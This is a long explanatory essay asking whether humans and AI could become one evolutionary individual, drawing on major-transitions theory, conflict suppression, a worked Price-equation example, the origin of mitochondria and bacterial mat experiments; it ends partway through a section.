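# Could Humans and Machines Become One Evolutionary Individual?

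## What makes a new evolutionary individual

A major evolutionary transition is a large change in how life is organised, or in how organisms store and pass on hereditary information. In some of these transitions, units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes formed the complex cell, cells formed plants and animals, and some insects formed colonies. Biologists call this narrower kind a transition in individuality, and a few of them now ask whether people and artificial intelligence could become parts of one evolving unit in the same way.

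The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) argued that such a union was within reach. He and Michael Hochberg returned to the idea two years later in a PNAS opinion piece, which the Santa Fe Institute covered in *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) sets out three possible routes, and Thore Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* proposes another.

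Nobody has observed humans and machines becoming one evolutionary individual. In this debate, an "individual" is a unit that reproduces and that natural selection acts on as a whole, so a person and a machine that became one would not necessarily share a mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what more a composite of one or more people and one or more AI systems would need to count as a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one.

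### The 1995 list and its two strands

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the framework in 1995, in the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They wanted to explain rising complexity. Nothing in evolutionary theory requires lineages to grow more complex, and bacteria and similar cells still dominate the planet, yet some lineages did become far more complex over about 3.5 billion years. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry traced this to a small number of events. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their list of eight:

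1. from replicating molecules to replicating molecules in compartments
2. from independent replicators to chromosomes
3. from RNA to DNA and protein
4. from prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) to eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus)
5. from asexual to sexual populations
6. from single-celled organisms to multicellular ones
7. from solitary individuals to colonies
8. from primate societies to human societies with language

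Two features recur in the list, though not every item has both. One is a change in how organisms store and transmit information. The other is that entities that could replicate independently before a transition can afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole. Clarke (2013), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, singles out this second observation as a main contribution of the book. For example, mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria and now multiply only within cells.

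The biologist David Queller remarked in 1997 that the major transitions framework amounted to two books, one on the acquisition of inheritance and one on cooperation. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, agrees and explains why. Anything that evolves by natural selection has to multiply and pass on variable traits. Evolution can therefore change what multiplies or how inheritance works, and the major transitions are the large changes of either kind.

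When genes linked up into chromosomes, inheritance changed, because linked genes replicate at the same moment and end up in the same offspring. The linkage also reduced conflict among the genes, as *Transitions in cognitive evolution* notes, and made possible gene networks that could never have formed from unlinked replicators.

In other transitions the strands do not occur together, and most later authors have separated them. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports a common complaint that the eight items had no theoretical unity. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) kept only the transitions that produce a new kind of individual, which excluded the genetic code, sex and language. They did this to make the transitions comparable. Every merger of formerly independent units raises the problem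 of how units with selfish interests come to form a mutually dependent group, so biologists can ask whether the answers are similar across cases. A new code or mating system need not raise that problem.

Sex shows how the narrower definition works. A mating pair does not become part of any further level of organisation, and mating pairs do not give rise to mating pairs. Szathmáry gives both arguments for dropping sex as a separate entry from his revised list. Sex does look a little like a merger, because two individuals take part in reproduction where one did before, and they share the benefits equally.

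Language fits the information strand very well. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, in which a system can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived. Genes and speech both have unlimited heredity. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) sorts the transitions into "Fusions" and "Information Leaps" and counts complex spoken language as a leap. But the people who acquired language still had children of their own, and speech did not turn them into parts that could reproduce only inside a larger body. West and colleagues therefore list humans among the cases that have not made the transition. Researchers still dispute whether human societies might qualify on other grounds, and *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of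 evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection with papers on both sides.

The two categories overlap somewhat, since an apparent change in information may also have been a fusion. Szathmáry, who calls the double approach "a feature rather than a bug", argues that the genetic code arose partly by merger. Suppose two cell lineages had partly different codes, each with some amino acids that the other lacked. If they merged into one cell, its proteins, including those that run the code, would soon use amino acids from both sets. After that, neither lineage could replicate alone.

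The distinction matters for people and AI because a leap in information would be much easier to show than a new individual. Robin and colleagues give a separate level to what they call dark information, which computer algorithms produce and people cannot reproduce without the technology. Accepting that level does not show whether any human's reproduction has become tied to any machine's.

### Darwinian populations

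The central idea in the individuality strand is the Darwinian population, a set of things that vary, reproduce with differing success, and have offspring that resemble them. In Clarke's formal statement of the conditions, each member of the population has a trait value, z, and a fitness, w, which for most purposes means its number of offspring. Natural selection can change the population if z differs between members, if differences in z go along with differences in w, and if w is heritable.

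These conditions are not specific to cells or genes, so they can hold at several levels at once. Rainey illustrates this with honeybees. Colonies differ from one another, they produce daughter colonies, and the daughters resemble the parent colony because each descends from the germline of a single queen. Colonies therefore form a Darwinian population, as do the bees inside them and the cells inside the bees.

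Clarke uses this to define a transition. In her State One, the things with heritable differences in fitness are free-living units, such as single cells. In State Two, they are aggregates of such units, and the parts within each aggregate no longer have heritable differences in fitness. She treats both states as ideals. Real organisms nearly always keep some competition among their parts, and many lineages have settled somewhere in between. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, describes sea anemones that form mat-like colonies in which some members reproduce and others are "warriors" that battle neighbouring colonies. Members interact only with those near them, and the colony as a whole is poorly integrated. It would be hard to say whether such a mat is one thing or many, and a theory of individuality does not have to settle the question.

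It is hard to explain how a population ever leaves State One. Reproduction by a group is a complicated ability, and the obvious explanation for a complicated ability is natural selection, but selection among groups requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions at first make groups vary, reproduce and pass on traits, although the groups have no such ability themselves. Over time the groups may evolve their own means of doing the same, which biologists call endogenisation.

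### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Queller also divided transitions in individuality by the kind of partners that join. In a fraternal transition, related units of the same kind join, as when cells formed bodies. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated units of different kinds join, as when two microbes formed the complex cell. "Egalitarian" refers to the partners' separate ancestry and does not imply equal power.

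Events happen in a different order in the two sorts. Identical cells have nothing to trade at the beginning. They first gain size, which helps with feeding or dispersal, and specialised cell types come later. Partners from different species bring different abilities from the start, and West and colleagues point out that they can be specialists before any group exists.

Inheritance is a harder problem on the egalitarian route. When a body grows from one cell, that cell carries the hereditary material for the whole. Two unlike partners each reproduce in their own way, so something has to keep them together across generations and in workable proportions. Rainey's 2026 paper describes the requirement as aligned reproductive interests plus the emergence of joint heredity. Most of the proposed unions between a person and an AI system would have to meet it, and those partners are about as unlike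 as partners can be. Biology offers limited guidance on this requirement. West and colleagues wrote in 2015 that formal theory was lacking on what eliminates conflict in a union between species.

### How parts stop competing

Conflict between parts constantly threatens any larger unit. In cancer, for example, a mutant cell ignores the signals to stop dividing, leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and harms the body they all depend on. Conflict suppression is any arrangement that stops parts from gaining reproductive success at the expense of the whole. Researchers use terms such as "cheats", "cooperators" and "policing" to describe effects on reproduction, without implying intention.

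Most of the theory is based on relatedness. Hamilton's rule predicts that helping will spread when rB > C, where C is the helper's loss of reproductive success, B is the recipient's gain, and r is how closely the two are related. The condition for conflict to vanish is stricter. According to West and colleagues, the helper must be as closely related to the young it could help to raise as to its own young. Then it gains nothing by favouring its own offspring, and selection favours whatever produces the most offspring in total.

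A single-cell bottleneck meets this condition. If every new body starts from one cell, all its cells are copies of that cell, so relatedness is 1 apart from new mutations. A mutant that cheats can spread within one body, but the next body again starts from a single cell. If that cell carries the mutation, every cell in the new body cheats, and the body suffers. The evolutionary record fits this theory. According to West and colleagues, multicellular life that cannot revert to single cells has arisen only where daughter cells stay attached after division. Cellular slime moulds instead form their multicellular stage by gathering separate cells, and they have remained multicellular for only part of their lives, with cheats persisting among them.

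Policing works differently, by removing the benefit of cheating. In honeybees, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own son and only 0.25 to her brother, the queen's son, so she would gain by laying. Her gain from her sisters' laying depends on how many males the queen mated with. With one father, a sister's son has a relatedness of 0.375, more than a brother's 0.25. With many fathers, most workers are half-sisters. A half-sister's son has a relatedness of only 0.125, so a worker passes on more of her genes by destroying that egg and letting a brother live. Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs so efficiently that selection now favours workers that do not try to lay.

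Reproductive division of labour removes the opportunity for one part to multiply in ways that harm the others. In most animals, only the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, contributes to the next generation. A liver cell can pass on its genes only by helping the germline cells that carry the same ones. Sterile workers in an insect colony are in a similar position. Szathmáry notes that unions of unlike partners cannot use this solution. In a lichen, a partnership of fungus and alga, no fungal cell can produce an algal cell, so both partners have to keep reproducing. To control conflict, they have to reproduce evenly, so that neither multiplies in a way that harms the other.

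Species achieve such control in several ways. If the symbionts living inside a host are all one clone and pass only from parent to offspring, they can increase only when the host does. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent also helps limit conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes. Where partners must find each other anew each generation, hosts often use sanctions. Legumes feed cooperative root bacteria better than uncooperative ones, and squid expel symbiotic bacteria that fail to glow. West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions can suppress competition enough to complete a transition.

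Biologists disagree about how much suppressing conflict matters compared with starting out free of it. Jacobus Boomsma holds that bodies and insect societies began in families so closely related that there was no conflict to resolve. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) agrees about bodies, but adds that they could start without conflict only because earlier transitions had already dealt with selfish genes and with rivalry between nucleus and organelles. He disagrees about insect families, where he sees real conflict from the outset, for example over whether a daughter might replace the founding queen. Both sides argue over fraternal examples, and neither position carries over directly to partners that share no ancestry, since kinship could hardly explain low conflict between them at the start.

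### Selection at two levels, in numbers

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s separates competition within groups from competition between them. For groups of equal size it can take this form:

w × Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(W × ΔP)

P is the share of cooperators in a group, W is the group's average fitness, and w is the average fitness of the whole population. Δp is the change in the population's share of cooperators over one generation. The covariance is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. E is the average over groups, and E(W × ΔP) is the within-group term, which is negative when cheats outbreed the cooperators in their group.

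Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with 8 cooperators and 2 cheats and the other with 2 cooperators and 8 cheats, so that half of the twenty cooperate. A cheat's fitness is 1 + 2p, where p is the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator's is 0.5 lower. Cheats do better than cooperators in both groups, with a fitness of 2.6 against 2.1 in the first and 1.4 against 0.9 in the second.

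The groups' average fitnesses are 2.2 and 1.3, and the overall average is 1.75. Each group differs from the overall average by 0.45 in fitness and by 0.3 in its share of cooperators, so the between-group term is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. In the first group, cooperators produce 16.8 of 22 offspring, and their share falls from 80% to 76.4%. In the second, they produce 1.8 of 13, and their share falls from 20% to 13.8%. Multiplying each change by its group's average fitness gives −0.08 in both cases, so the within-group term is −0.08. The two terms add up to 0.055, and dividing this by the overall average fitness of 1.75 gives a gain of 0.031. Cooperators therefore rise from 50% to 53.1% of the population, even though their share falls in both groups.

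Now let policing cut the cost of cooperation to 0.1. The within-group term shrinks to −0.016, the between-group term grows to 0.171, and cooperators rise to 57.9%. (If the police instead took 0.4 from every cheat and left the cost of cooperating at 0.5, the two terms would be unchanged but average fitness would be lower, and cooperators would reach 60%.) The same arithmetic also covers two other ways of sorting the twenty individuals:

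| Cooperators in the two groups | Cost | Between-group term | Within-group term | Cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.135 | −0.080 | 53.1% |
| 8 and 2, with policing | 0.1 | 0.171 | −0.016 | 57.9% |
| 10 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 71.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | 42.9% |

The third row shows the effect of a single-cell bottleneck. Each group contains only one type, so cheats have no cooperators to exploit, and cooperation spreads faster than it did under policing, even with the full fitness penalty for cooperating. In the last row, the groups are identical, so there are no differences between them for selection to act on, and cooperation declines. The benefit is the same in every row. West and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of life, where the way groups form explains more transitions than policing does.

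The first row makes cooperation look more stable than it is because it covers only one generation. If the same two groups persisted, cheats would keep gaining within each until few cooperators remained. Something has to keep recreating differences between groups, and this usually happens when old groups found new ones.

The calculation is limited because it counts offspring individuals but not offspring groups. Many ordinary social animals would get a positive result without being on the way to becoming a new evolutionary individual. Szathmáry addresses this with a three-stage sequence taken from the philosopher Samir Okasha. At first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Later, it is the number of new groups the group founds, which is still proportional to the members' average fitness. In the last stage, the two are no longer proportional, as in a body, where most cells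 leave no descendants. According to Szathmáry, partners of different kinds cannot reach the last stage because each must keep reproducing.

### Five tests

These ideas combine into five tests for any candidate, living or partly artificial.

1. Composites vary. There must be many of them, separate enough to count, and they must differ in ways that affect how well they do.
2. Composites reproduce, and offspring composites resemble their parents. Lasting a long time does not count as reproduction, nor does improving with age. The resemblance must also extend to the combination, since a child may take after its parents while its partner comes from somewhere else entirely.
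3. The parts have lost independent reproduction. Units that could once replicate alone can now do so only within the composite.
4. Conflict between the parts is suppressed, so that no part regularly gains offspring at the expense of the whole.
5. Selection has produced traits that serve the whole. A useful side effect is not enough. Leaf-cutter ants weed foreign strands out of the fungus gardens they live on because mixed strains grow badly, and the weeding also happens to bring the long-term interests of ants and fungus closer together. That second effect is real, but it is not what selection favoured the weeding for.

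The first two tests determine whether composites form a Darwinian population. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) applies the same requirement to human–AI systems, which would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation. West and colleagues define a transition by the third and fourth tests. They expect the fifth to follow when conflict is negligible, because only then does selection on the parts also maximise the group's success.

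All five are matters of degree. According to West and colleagues, colonies of the ant *Formica exsecta* act as one unit when they forage, but the queen and workers still conflict over the ratio of sons to daughters. Lost independence can also sometimes be regained, as in parasites that have lost their mitochondria entirely. Szathmáry does not require all five. If formerly independent units join, gain from one another's functions and show some novelty in inheritance, even in rudimentary form, he regards the population as definitely on its way to a major transition. West and colleagues are more cautious because many cooperative groups never go any further, and their stricter reading is safer for partnerships only a few years old.

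Mutual dependence alone does not meet the tests. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers depend on one another to reproduce, yet West and colleagues leave these bees off their list of completed transitions because 5 to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, far more than a colony can use. Dependence between species is even more common. As Godfrey-Smith observes, many animals need bacteria for normal life, but an animal that picks up its bacteria from its surroundings does not pass on a particular partnership to its young. A lion needs a lioness to mate with and zebras to eat, and the zebras need grass, but these dependencies do not make the savannah an organism.

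## The eukaryotic cell: two lineages that became one

Every animal, plant and fungus descends from a merger of two microbes about two billion years ago. One was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but has different membranes. The other was a bacterium, whose descendants are the mitochondria. Writers on human–AI union compare it to this merger more often than to any other, sometimes likening people to the mitochondria.

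Biologists are fairly sure that the host came from the Asgard archaea. *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) describes this group as the closest known relatives of eukaryotes. Biologists are also fairly sure that the bacterium was an alphaproteobacterium or a near relative of that group. They are much less certain what happened between the first contact and the finished cell, because no living species preserves a halfway stage.

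### From neighbour to organelle

The two microbes probably lived side by side at first. Many Asgard archaea survive by cross-feeding, in which one microbe lives on what another gives off. *Prometheoarchaeum syntrophicum*, which Japanese researchers grew from deep marine sediment, is only about 550 nanometres across and has tentacles that touch nearby bacteria and allow an exchange of molecules. *Microbes as Key Players During Evolution* links this archaeon to a three-step model in which the host entangled a bacterium, engulfed it and finally made it a permanent part of the cell. Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2026), in *Eukaryotes’ closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic peptidotrophic archaea*, have since grown two strains from the archaeal branch closest to eukaryotes, and these also depend on partner microbes.

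The bacterium could have got inside in several ways. The host may have swallowed it, as an amoeba swallows food. The area of contact between the two cells may have grown until one surrounded the other, or the bacterium may have invaded. A swallowed cell starts out wrapped in a piece of its host's membrane, but mitochondria have no such wrapping. In *Breath-giving cooperation*, Zachar and Szathmáry (2017) conclude that the wrapping either broke down or never existed, which leaves all three possibilities open.

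The bacterium arrived with all the genes that a free-living cell needs. Nobody can count them directly, but bacteria today typically have genes for thousands of proteins. Gabaldón and Huynen (2007), in *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle*, looked for protein families whose evolutionary trees join eukaryotes to alphaproteobacteria. They found 842 with a strict test and 1,026 with a looser one, and regarded both figures as minimum estimates. When they tested their method on proteins whose genes are still in the mitochondria of one single-celled eukaryote, it missed 28% to 37% of them. It also cannot detect a gene that every living eukaryote has lost. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, report that earlier reconstructions ranged from 396 to 1,026 families.

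Human mitochondria keep 37 genes, 13 for proteins and 24 for RNA molecules, according to *MtDNA deletions and aging*. Mitochondria had already lost most of their original genes by the time of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* estimates that this ancestor had mitochondrial genes for at least 69 proteins. The most gene-rich mitochondrial genome known today has genes for 66.

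Some of the bacterium's genes did the same job as genes the host already had, and these were lost. Others moved to the host's genome. In such a move, a copy of the gene ends up in the host's chromosomes, and the host cell starts making the protein. If the protein can get into the bacterium, the bacterium no longer needs its own copy of the gene, and a mutation can delete it without harm. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* lists possible advantages of the move, including escape from Muller's ratchet, the steady build-up of harmful mutations in a genome that does not recombine.

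Little of this could happen without a way to import proteins into the mitochondrion. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated duplications in two gene families of the import machinery to between 2.24 and 1.99 billion years ago, close to their estimate of about 2.2 billion years ago for the merger. About 99% of the proteins in human mitochondria now come from genes in the nucleus. The cell makes them outside the mitochondrion and then imports them.

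Many of these proteins never belonged to the bacterium. Gabaldón and Huynen found that eukaryotic proteins had replaced the bacterial ones for copying DNA, reading genes and dividing. They concluded that the host had "hijacked" its partner, though the host, an archaeon, had no plan to do so. They observed that the instructions for running and copying a mitochondrion now lie almost entirely in the nuclear genome.

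A human mitochondrion has only 13 protein genes and cannot live alone. The host's dependence is weaker, since at least one free-living single-celled eukaryote, *Monocercomonoides exilis*, appears to have lost its mitochondria completely. Chen and colleagues' software flagged only 23 of its proteins as mitochondrial, about 0.1% of the total, and none of them carried the usual signal for import into mitochondria.

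Chloroplasts descend from bacteria that entered the ancestors of plants 1.0 to 1.5 billion years ago, and the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a similar structure only about 100 million years ago. In both cases the captured microbe's genome shrank, as the mitochondrial genome did.

### Why one parent supplies the mitochondria

A single cell contains hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, each with its own DNA. A mutation can make one copy of that DNA replicate faster but impair respiration. The mutant then spreads within the cell, even though it makes the cell less able to compete with other cells. *Different degree of paternal mtDNA leakage between male and female progeny* describes cases of this in yeast, the mould *Neurospora* and the worm *C. elegans*, where mitochondrial DNA with large deletions can outnumber intact copies.

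In most sexual species only one parent, usually the mother, passes on mitochondria. This can keep a harmful mitochondrial fault from spreading. Suppose a faulty mitochondrion takes over any cell it enters, one in five affected offspring die before they can breed, and 1% of parents carry the fault. If both parents pass on mitochondria, an affected mother or father gives the fault to every child, and the share of affected parents rises to 1.6% in the next generation and 78% after ten. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, affected fathers give the fault to none of their children, and the share falls to about 0.1% after ten generations.

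More generally, if s is the share of affected offspring that die, the number of carriers changes each generation by a factor of about 2(1 − s) under two-parent inheritance while the fault is rare, and by 1 − s under one-parent inheritance. A mitochondrion that kills almost half of its carriers can therefore still spread if both parents transmit it, whereas if only one does, any harm makes it decline unless new mutations keep recreating it.

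An experiment with the fungus *Cryptococcus neoformans* supports this reasoning. A nuclear gene, *SXI1α*, normally ensures that offspring get their mitochondria from one parent. *Deletion of the sex-determining gene SXI1α enhances the spread of mitochondrial introns* reports that, without the gene, stretches of mitochondrial DNA that copy themselves into new sites spread more readily. The experiment shows that one-parent inheritance holds selfish DNA back, but not that it evolved to do so.

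*Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* favours another explanation for one-parent inheritance, in which a mixture of mitochondrial types in the same cell is itself harmful. A further explanation is that one-parent inheritance makes the mitochondria within a cell more alike and increases the differences between cells, so selection can remove ordinary harmful mutations more easily. The same shift helped cooperators in the two-level arithmetic of the previous section. In the model in *Dynamics of mitochondrial inheritance in the evolution of binary mating types* (Hadjivasiliou, Lane and colleagues, 2013), one-parent inheritance raised fitness both under selfish conflict and under the build-up of mutations. Its advantage shrank as it became common, because some of the benefit spread to individuals that still inherited from both parents.

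Whatever the reason, inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent has evolved repeatedly, so this way of suppressing conflict did not arise just once, with the merger. Some species make sperm without mitochondria, and others destroy the sperm's mitochondria in the fertilised egg or embryo. Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017), in *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, take this variety as a sign of multiple origins and shifting selection.

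### Male-sterile plants

One-parent inheritance also creates a conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, but their mitochondria typically pass to the next generation only through the female side. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen therefore doesn't hinder the mitochondria's spread, and helps it if the plant puts the spared resources into more seeds. But the nuclear genes lose pollen, one of their two routes into the next generation. *Selfish genetic elements* describes the English botanist Dan Lewis's account of this as one of the earliest clear statements that genes within one organism can be in conflict.

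Botanists call the result cytoplasmic male sterility, and *Pentatricopeptide repeat 153 (PPR153) restores maize C-type cytoplasmic male sterility* reports that it occurs in at least 140 plant species. The cause is usually a new mitochondrial gene, assembled by chance from pieces of other mitochondrial sequences. Nuclear "restorer" genes can counter the sterility. Many code for proteins that bind to particular RNA molecules in the mitochondria, so the nucleus restores pollen through the same protein-import route that keeps the mitochondria running. Different plants have evolved different sterility genes and restorers. Seed companies use the system to produce hybrids, because a maize plant without pollen cannot fertilise itself.

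### Mutual benefit, capture or infection

Mitochondria now supply the cell with ATP, the molecule that powers most of its work, but Zachar and Szathmáry call it fallacious to infer from this that the partnership began as a trade. A bacterium does not export ATP to its surroundings. It could do so only once it had a carrier protein in its inner membrane, which happened after the two cells had joined, so something else must have kept them together until then.

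They compared eight hypotheses against twelve questions, such as what each partner lived on and how the bacteria got into the host's daughter cells. None answered all twelve. The hypotheses fall into three families according to who benefited at first.

On the first view, both did. The best-known version is the hydrogen hypothesis, in which the host depended on hydrogen that the bacterium released. It answered more of the twelve questions than any rival, and cross-feeding among the Asgard archaea fits this family of hypotheses well. Zachar and Szathmáry object that there is no known case of cross-feeding between two simple cells leading to one living permanently inside the other. Cells that feed each other can also drift apart when they divide, so it is hard to explain on these hypotheses how the pair became heritable.

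If the host was instead a predator that captured the bacterium as food, it is easy to explain how the bacterium got inside but harder to explain how it survived. One suggestion is that the host kept some of its prey alive and digested them when food was short, much as a farmer keeps livestock. Another is that the prey leaked something useful, so hosts that delayed digesting them did better.

The third possibility is infection. A parasite already multiplies inside its host, and its descendants end up in both daughter cells when the host divides. It may also have had a protein for taking ATP from the host, and that protein could later have been adapted or replaced so that ATP flowed the other way. But a harmful infection makes the host less likely to survive and reproduce, so infected lineages should have died out before any benefit evolved.

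The case for infection relied partly on family trees. *Phylogenomic Reconstruction Indicates Mitochondrial Ancestor Was an Energy Parasite* placed mitochondria inside the Rickettsiales, an order of bacteria that live within other cells. More recent trees from Kay and colleagues place the mitochondrial branch beside the main group of alphaproteobacteria, not within it. Zachar and Szathmáry had already warned that fast-evolving genomes can group together in such trees without being closely related. A parasitic start remains possible, but this evidence for it has weakened.

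### How much of the order is known

Comparing living species usually shows which features came first, because some species have one feature without the other. This doesn't work for the origin of eukaryotes, because the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes probably had all the major features already (Blackstone 2016, *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding the Origin of Eukaryotes*). A few lineages without ordinary mitochondria once seemed to have survived from before the merger, and some biologists recently revived that idea for the Metamonada, a group of single-celled organisms. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* instead finds evidence that their ancestors had mitochondria and lost most of them. Only 0.5% of the group's ancestral gene families trace to alphaproteobacteria, compared with 16% among the proteins of their reduced,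 mitochondrion-like bodies.

The main disagreement is about whether the bacterium arrived early and made complexity possible, or joined a host that was already complex. Kay and colleagues addressed this by dating gene duplications in 135 gene families. After a gene duplicates, the two copies diverge, so the difference between them indicates how long ago the duplication happened. They used fossils and a tree of life to estimate the rate of divergence. About 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin came before the merger. If these dates are right, the host already had an elaborate internal skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus by the time of the merger.

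Chen and colleagues also conclude that mitochondria came late, but they measured time by branch lengths in gene trees, which may be unreliable. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on energy-producing proteins that presumably all arrived together with the bacterium. They found that the branch lengths differed more than a hundredfold, and suggest that a gene's branch length reflects how much the gene had to change to work in its new cell more than how long it had been there.

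Even so, Tobiasson and colleagues favour a late arrival because of the ancestry of eukaryotic genes. Asgard archaea account for about half of the ancestry signal in the team's most reliable set of core eukaryotic genes, across nearly every system of the cell, while the alphaproteobacterial share is small and mostly confined to the mitochondrion. If the bacterium had set off the reorganisation of the cell, one might expect its genes to be more widespread. This evidence is indirect, since a partner can change a cell greatly without leaving many genes in it.

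A late arrival therefore looks more likely than an early one, and Kay and colleagues' dates are the best direct support for it. Those dates still depend on a model of how evolutionary rates vary, and they accept that the real pattern was more complicated. The host they reconstruct also doesn't resemble any archaeon now in culture. The strains that Imachi and colleagues grew are closer to eukaryotes than those grown earlier, but they are internally simple, so most of the host's complexity would have had to evolve on a branch with no known survivors other than eukaryotes. The dates also don't establish whether the ability to swallow other cells evolved before the bacterium arrived, which is the most important open question for the capture hypothesis.

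### The five tests applied

The eukaryotic cell passes the five tests, with some reservations about the third and fourth.

Cells vary in both their nuclear and their mitochondrial genes, and they reproduce as wholes. A dividing cell gives each daughter a nucleus and a share of the mitochondria. Sex complicates the second test slightly, because the father's nuclear genes join mitochondria from the mother, so the exact combination changes in every generation. But the nuclear genes and the mitochondria always come from the same species, and the two sets of genes are together in every generation.

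Mitochondria have lost independent reproduction entirely. The host's loss is less complete, since *Monocercomonoides* reproduces without mitochondria. Conflict is low but not absent, since male-sterile plants are common. The import machinery is a good example of a trait that serves the whole. Chen and colleagues find that much of it evolved after the merger and before the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. It moves the host's proteins into what was a resident bacterium, so it would have had no function in either partner alone.

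It is harder to say when the pair first became one individual. Bourke reports Jacobus Boomsma's criterion, that the new organism began when the host completely enclosed the bacteria and the two reproduced together. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, likewise require the partners to be inherited together, because otherwise selection cannot act on the combination as a whole.

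A human–AI union would have to match two features of this case. Both partners came from lineages that already reproduced, varied and evolved on their own, and their reproduction became physically tied. Once the bacteria lived inside the host, their descendants could pass to the next generation of hosts when the host divided, and a bacterial lineage that ruined its host was likely to die with it. The reproduction of a person and an AI system would have to be tied as closely, so that neither could regularly leave descendants without the other.

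## Bacterial communities bred as units

In the eukaryotic cell, one partner lived inside the other, so a dividing host could pass on both. Partners that stay physically separate have no such built-in way of being passed on together, and neither do the cells in a loose clump. In several experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, researchers provide one. They keep groups of cells in separate containers, discard some groups, use others to start new ones, and test whether the groups begin to evolve as units.

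### Where group reproduction comes from

Selection among groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it requires groups that already do. Rainey complains that biologists have tended to dismiss this problem, as if the abilities of single cells carried over to groups. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, also find it hard to describe a transition without circularity, because the new individual, its inheritance and the new level of selection all arise from one process.

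If a mutation stops daughter cells from separating, the cells form clusters, which can reproduce by breaking apart. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) accept that such clusters can vary, reproduce and resemble their parents without outside help. They propose ecological scaffolding for cases where the cells have no such trait.

The standard example is a pond with reeds. Bacteria in the water use up the oxygen, so cells grow better at the surface, but they need something to cling to there. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge, so the mats can differ from one another. Eventually a mat grows too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat may then colonise the bare reed, and the new mat will resemble the one they came from.

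These mats form a Darwinian population, although no cell has evolved any trait for life in a group. Within a mat, selection favours the fastest-dividing cells from hour to hour. Across the pond, it favours mats that last longer, because they have more chances to colonise empty reeds, so slower cells that use resources to make glue may do better in the long run. Without the reeds, selection between mats would stop, unless the mats had evolved their own means of holding together and reproducing, which would be endogenisation. Bourrat and colleagues' example is a sticky matrix between cells that keeps a group together after the outside structure has gone.

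The pond is a thought experiment. Bourrat and colleagues suggest tidal pools as a natural counterpart, but they concede that real cases are hard to find, because a scaffold disappears once evolution has made it unnecessary. The idea is therefore hard to test on transitions that happened long ago, and most of the evidence for it comes from models and laboratory experiments.

### Mats with a life cycle

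Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, replaced the reeds with glass vials of broth. In still vials, mutants called wrinkly spreaders readily arise and overproduce a glue, forming a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so "smooth" mutants that make none soon spread within the mat and weaken it until it collapses. These smooth cells are cheats in the evolutionary sense, but the team made them the mat's means of reproduction, and the mat had no other way of leaving offspring.

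Each generation lasted nine days. A mat grew from one wrinkly colony for six days, after which it had to be intact and contain some smooth cells. The researchers moved only the smooth cells to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce wrinkly cells again. One colony of the most common wrinkly type then founded the next mat. A line that failed at any of these steps went extinct. At first, the changes from wrinkly to smooth and back depended on chance mutations, and all 120 lines in a preliminary trial were extinct by the sixth generation.

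In the main experiment, the team divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line died, a randomly chosen survivor, normally from the same population, replaced it, much as cells from one mat colonise an empty reed. Each population had about five such replacements per generation. After ten generations, the evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors, but their mats contained fewer cells.

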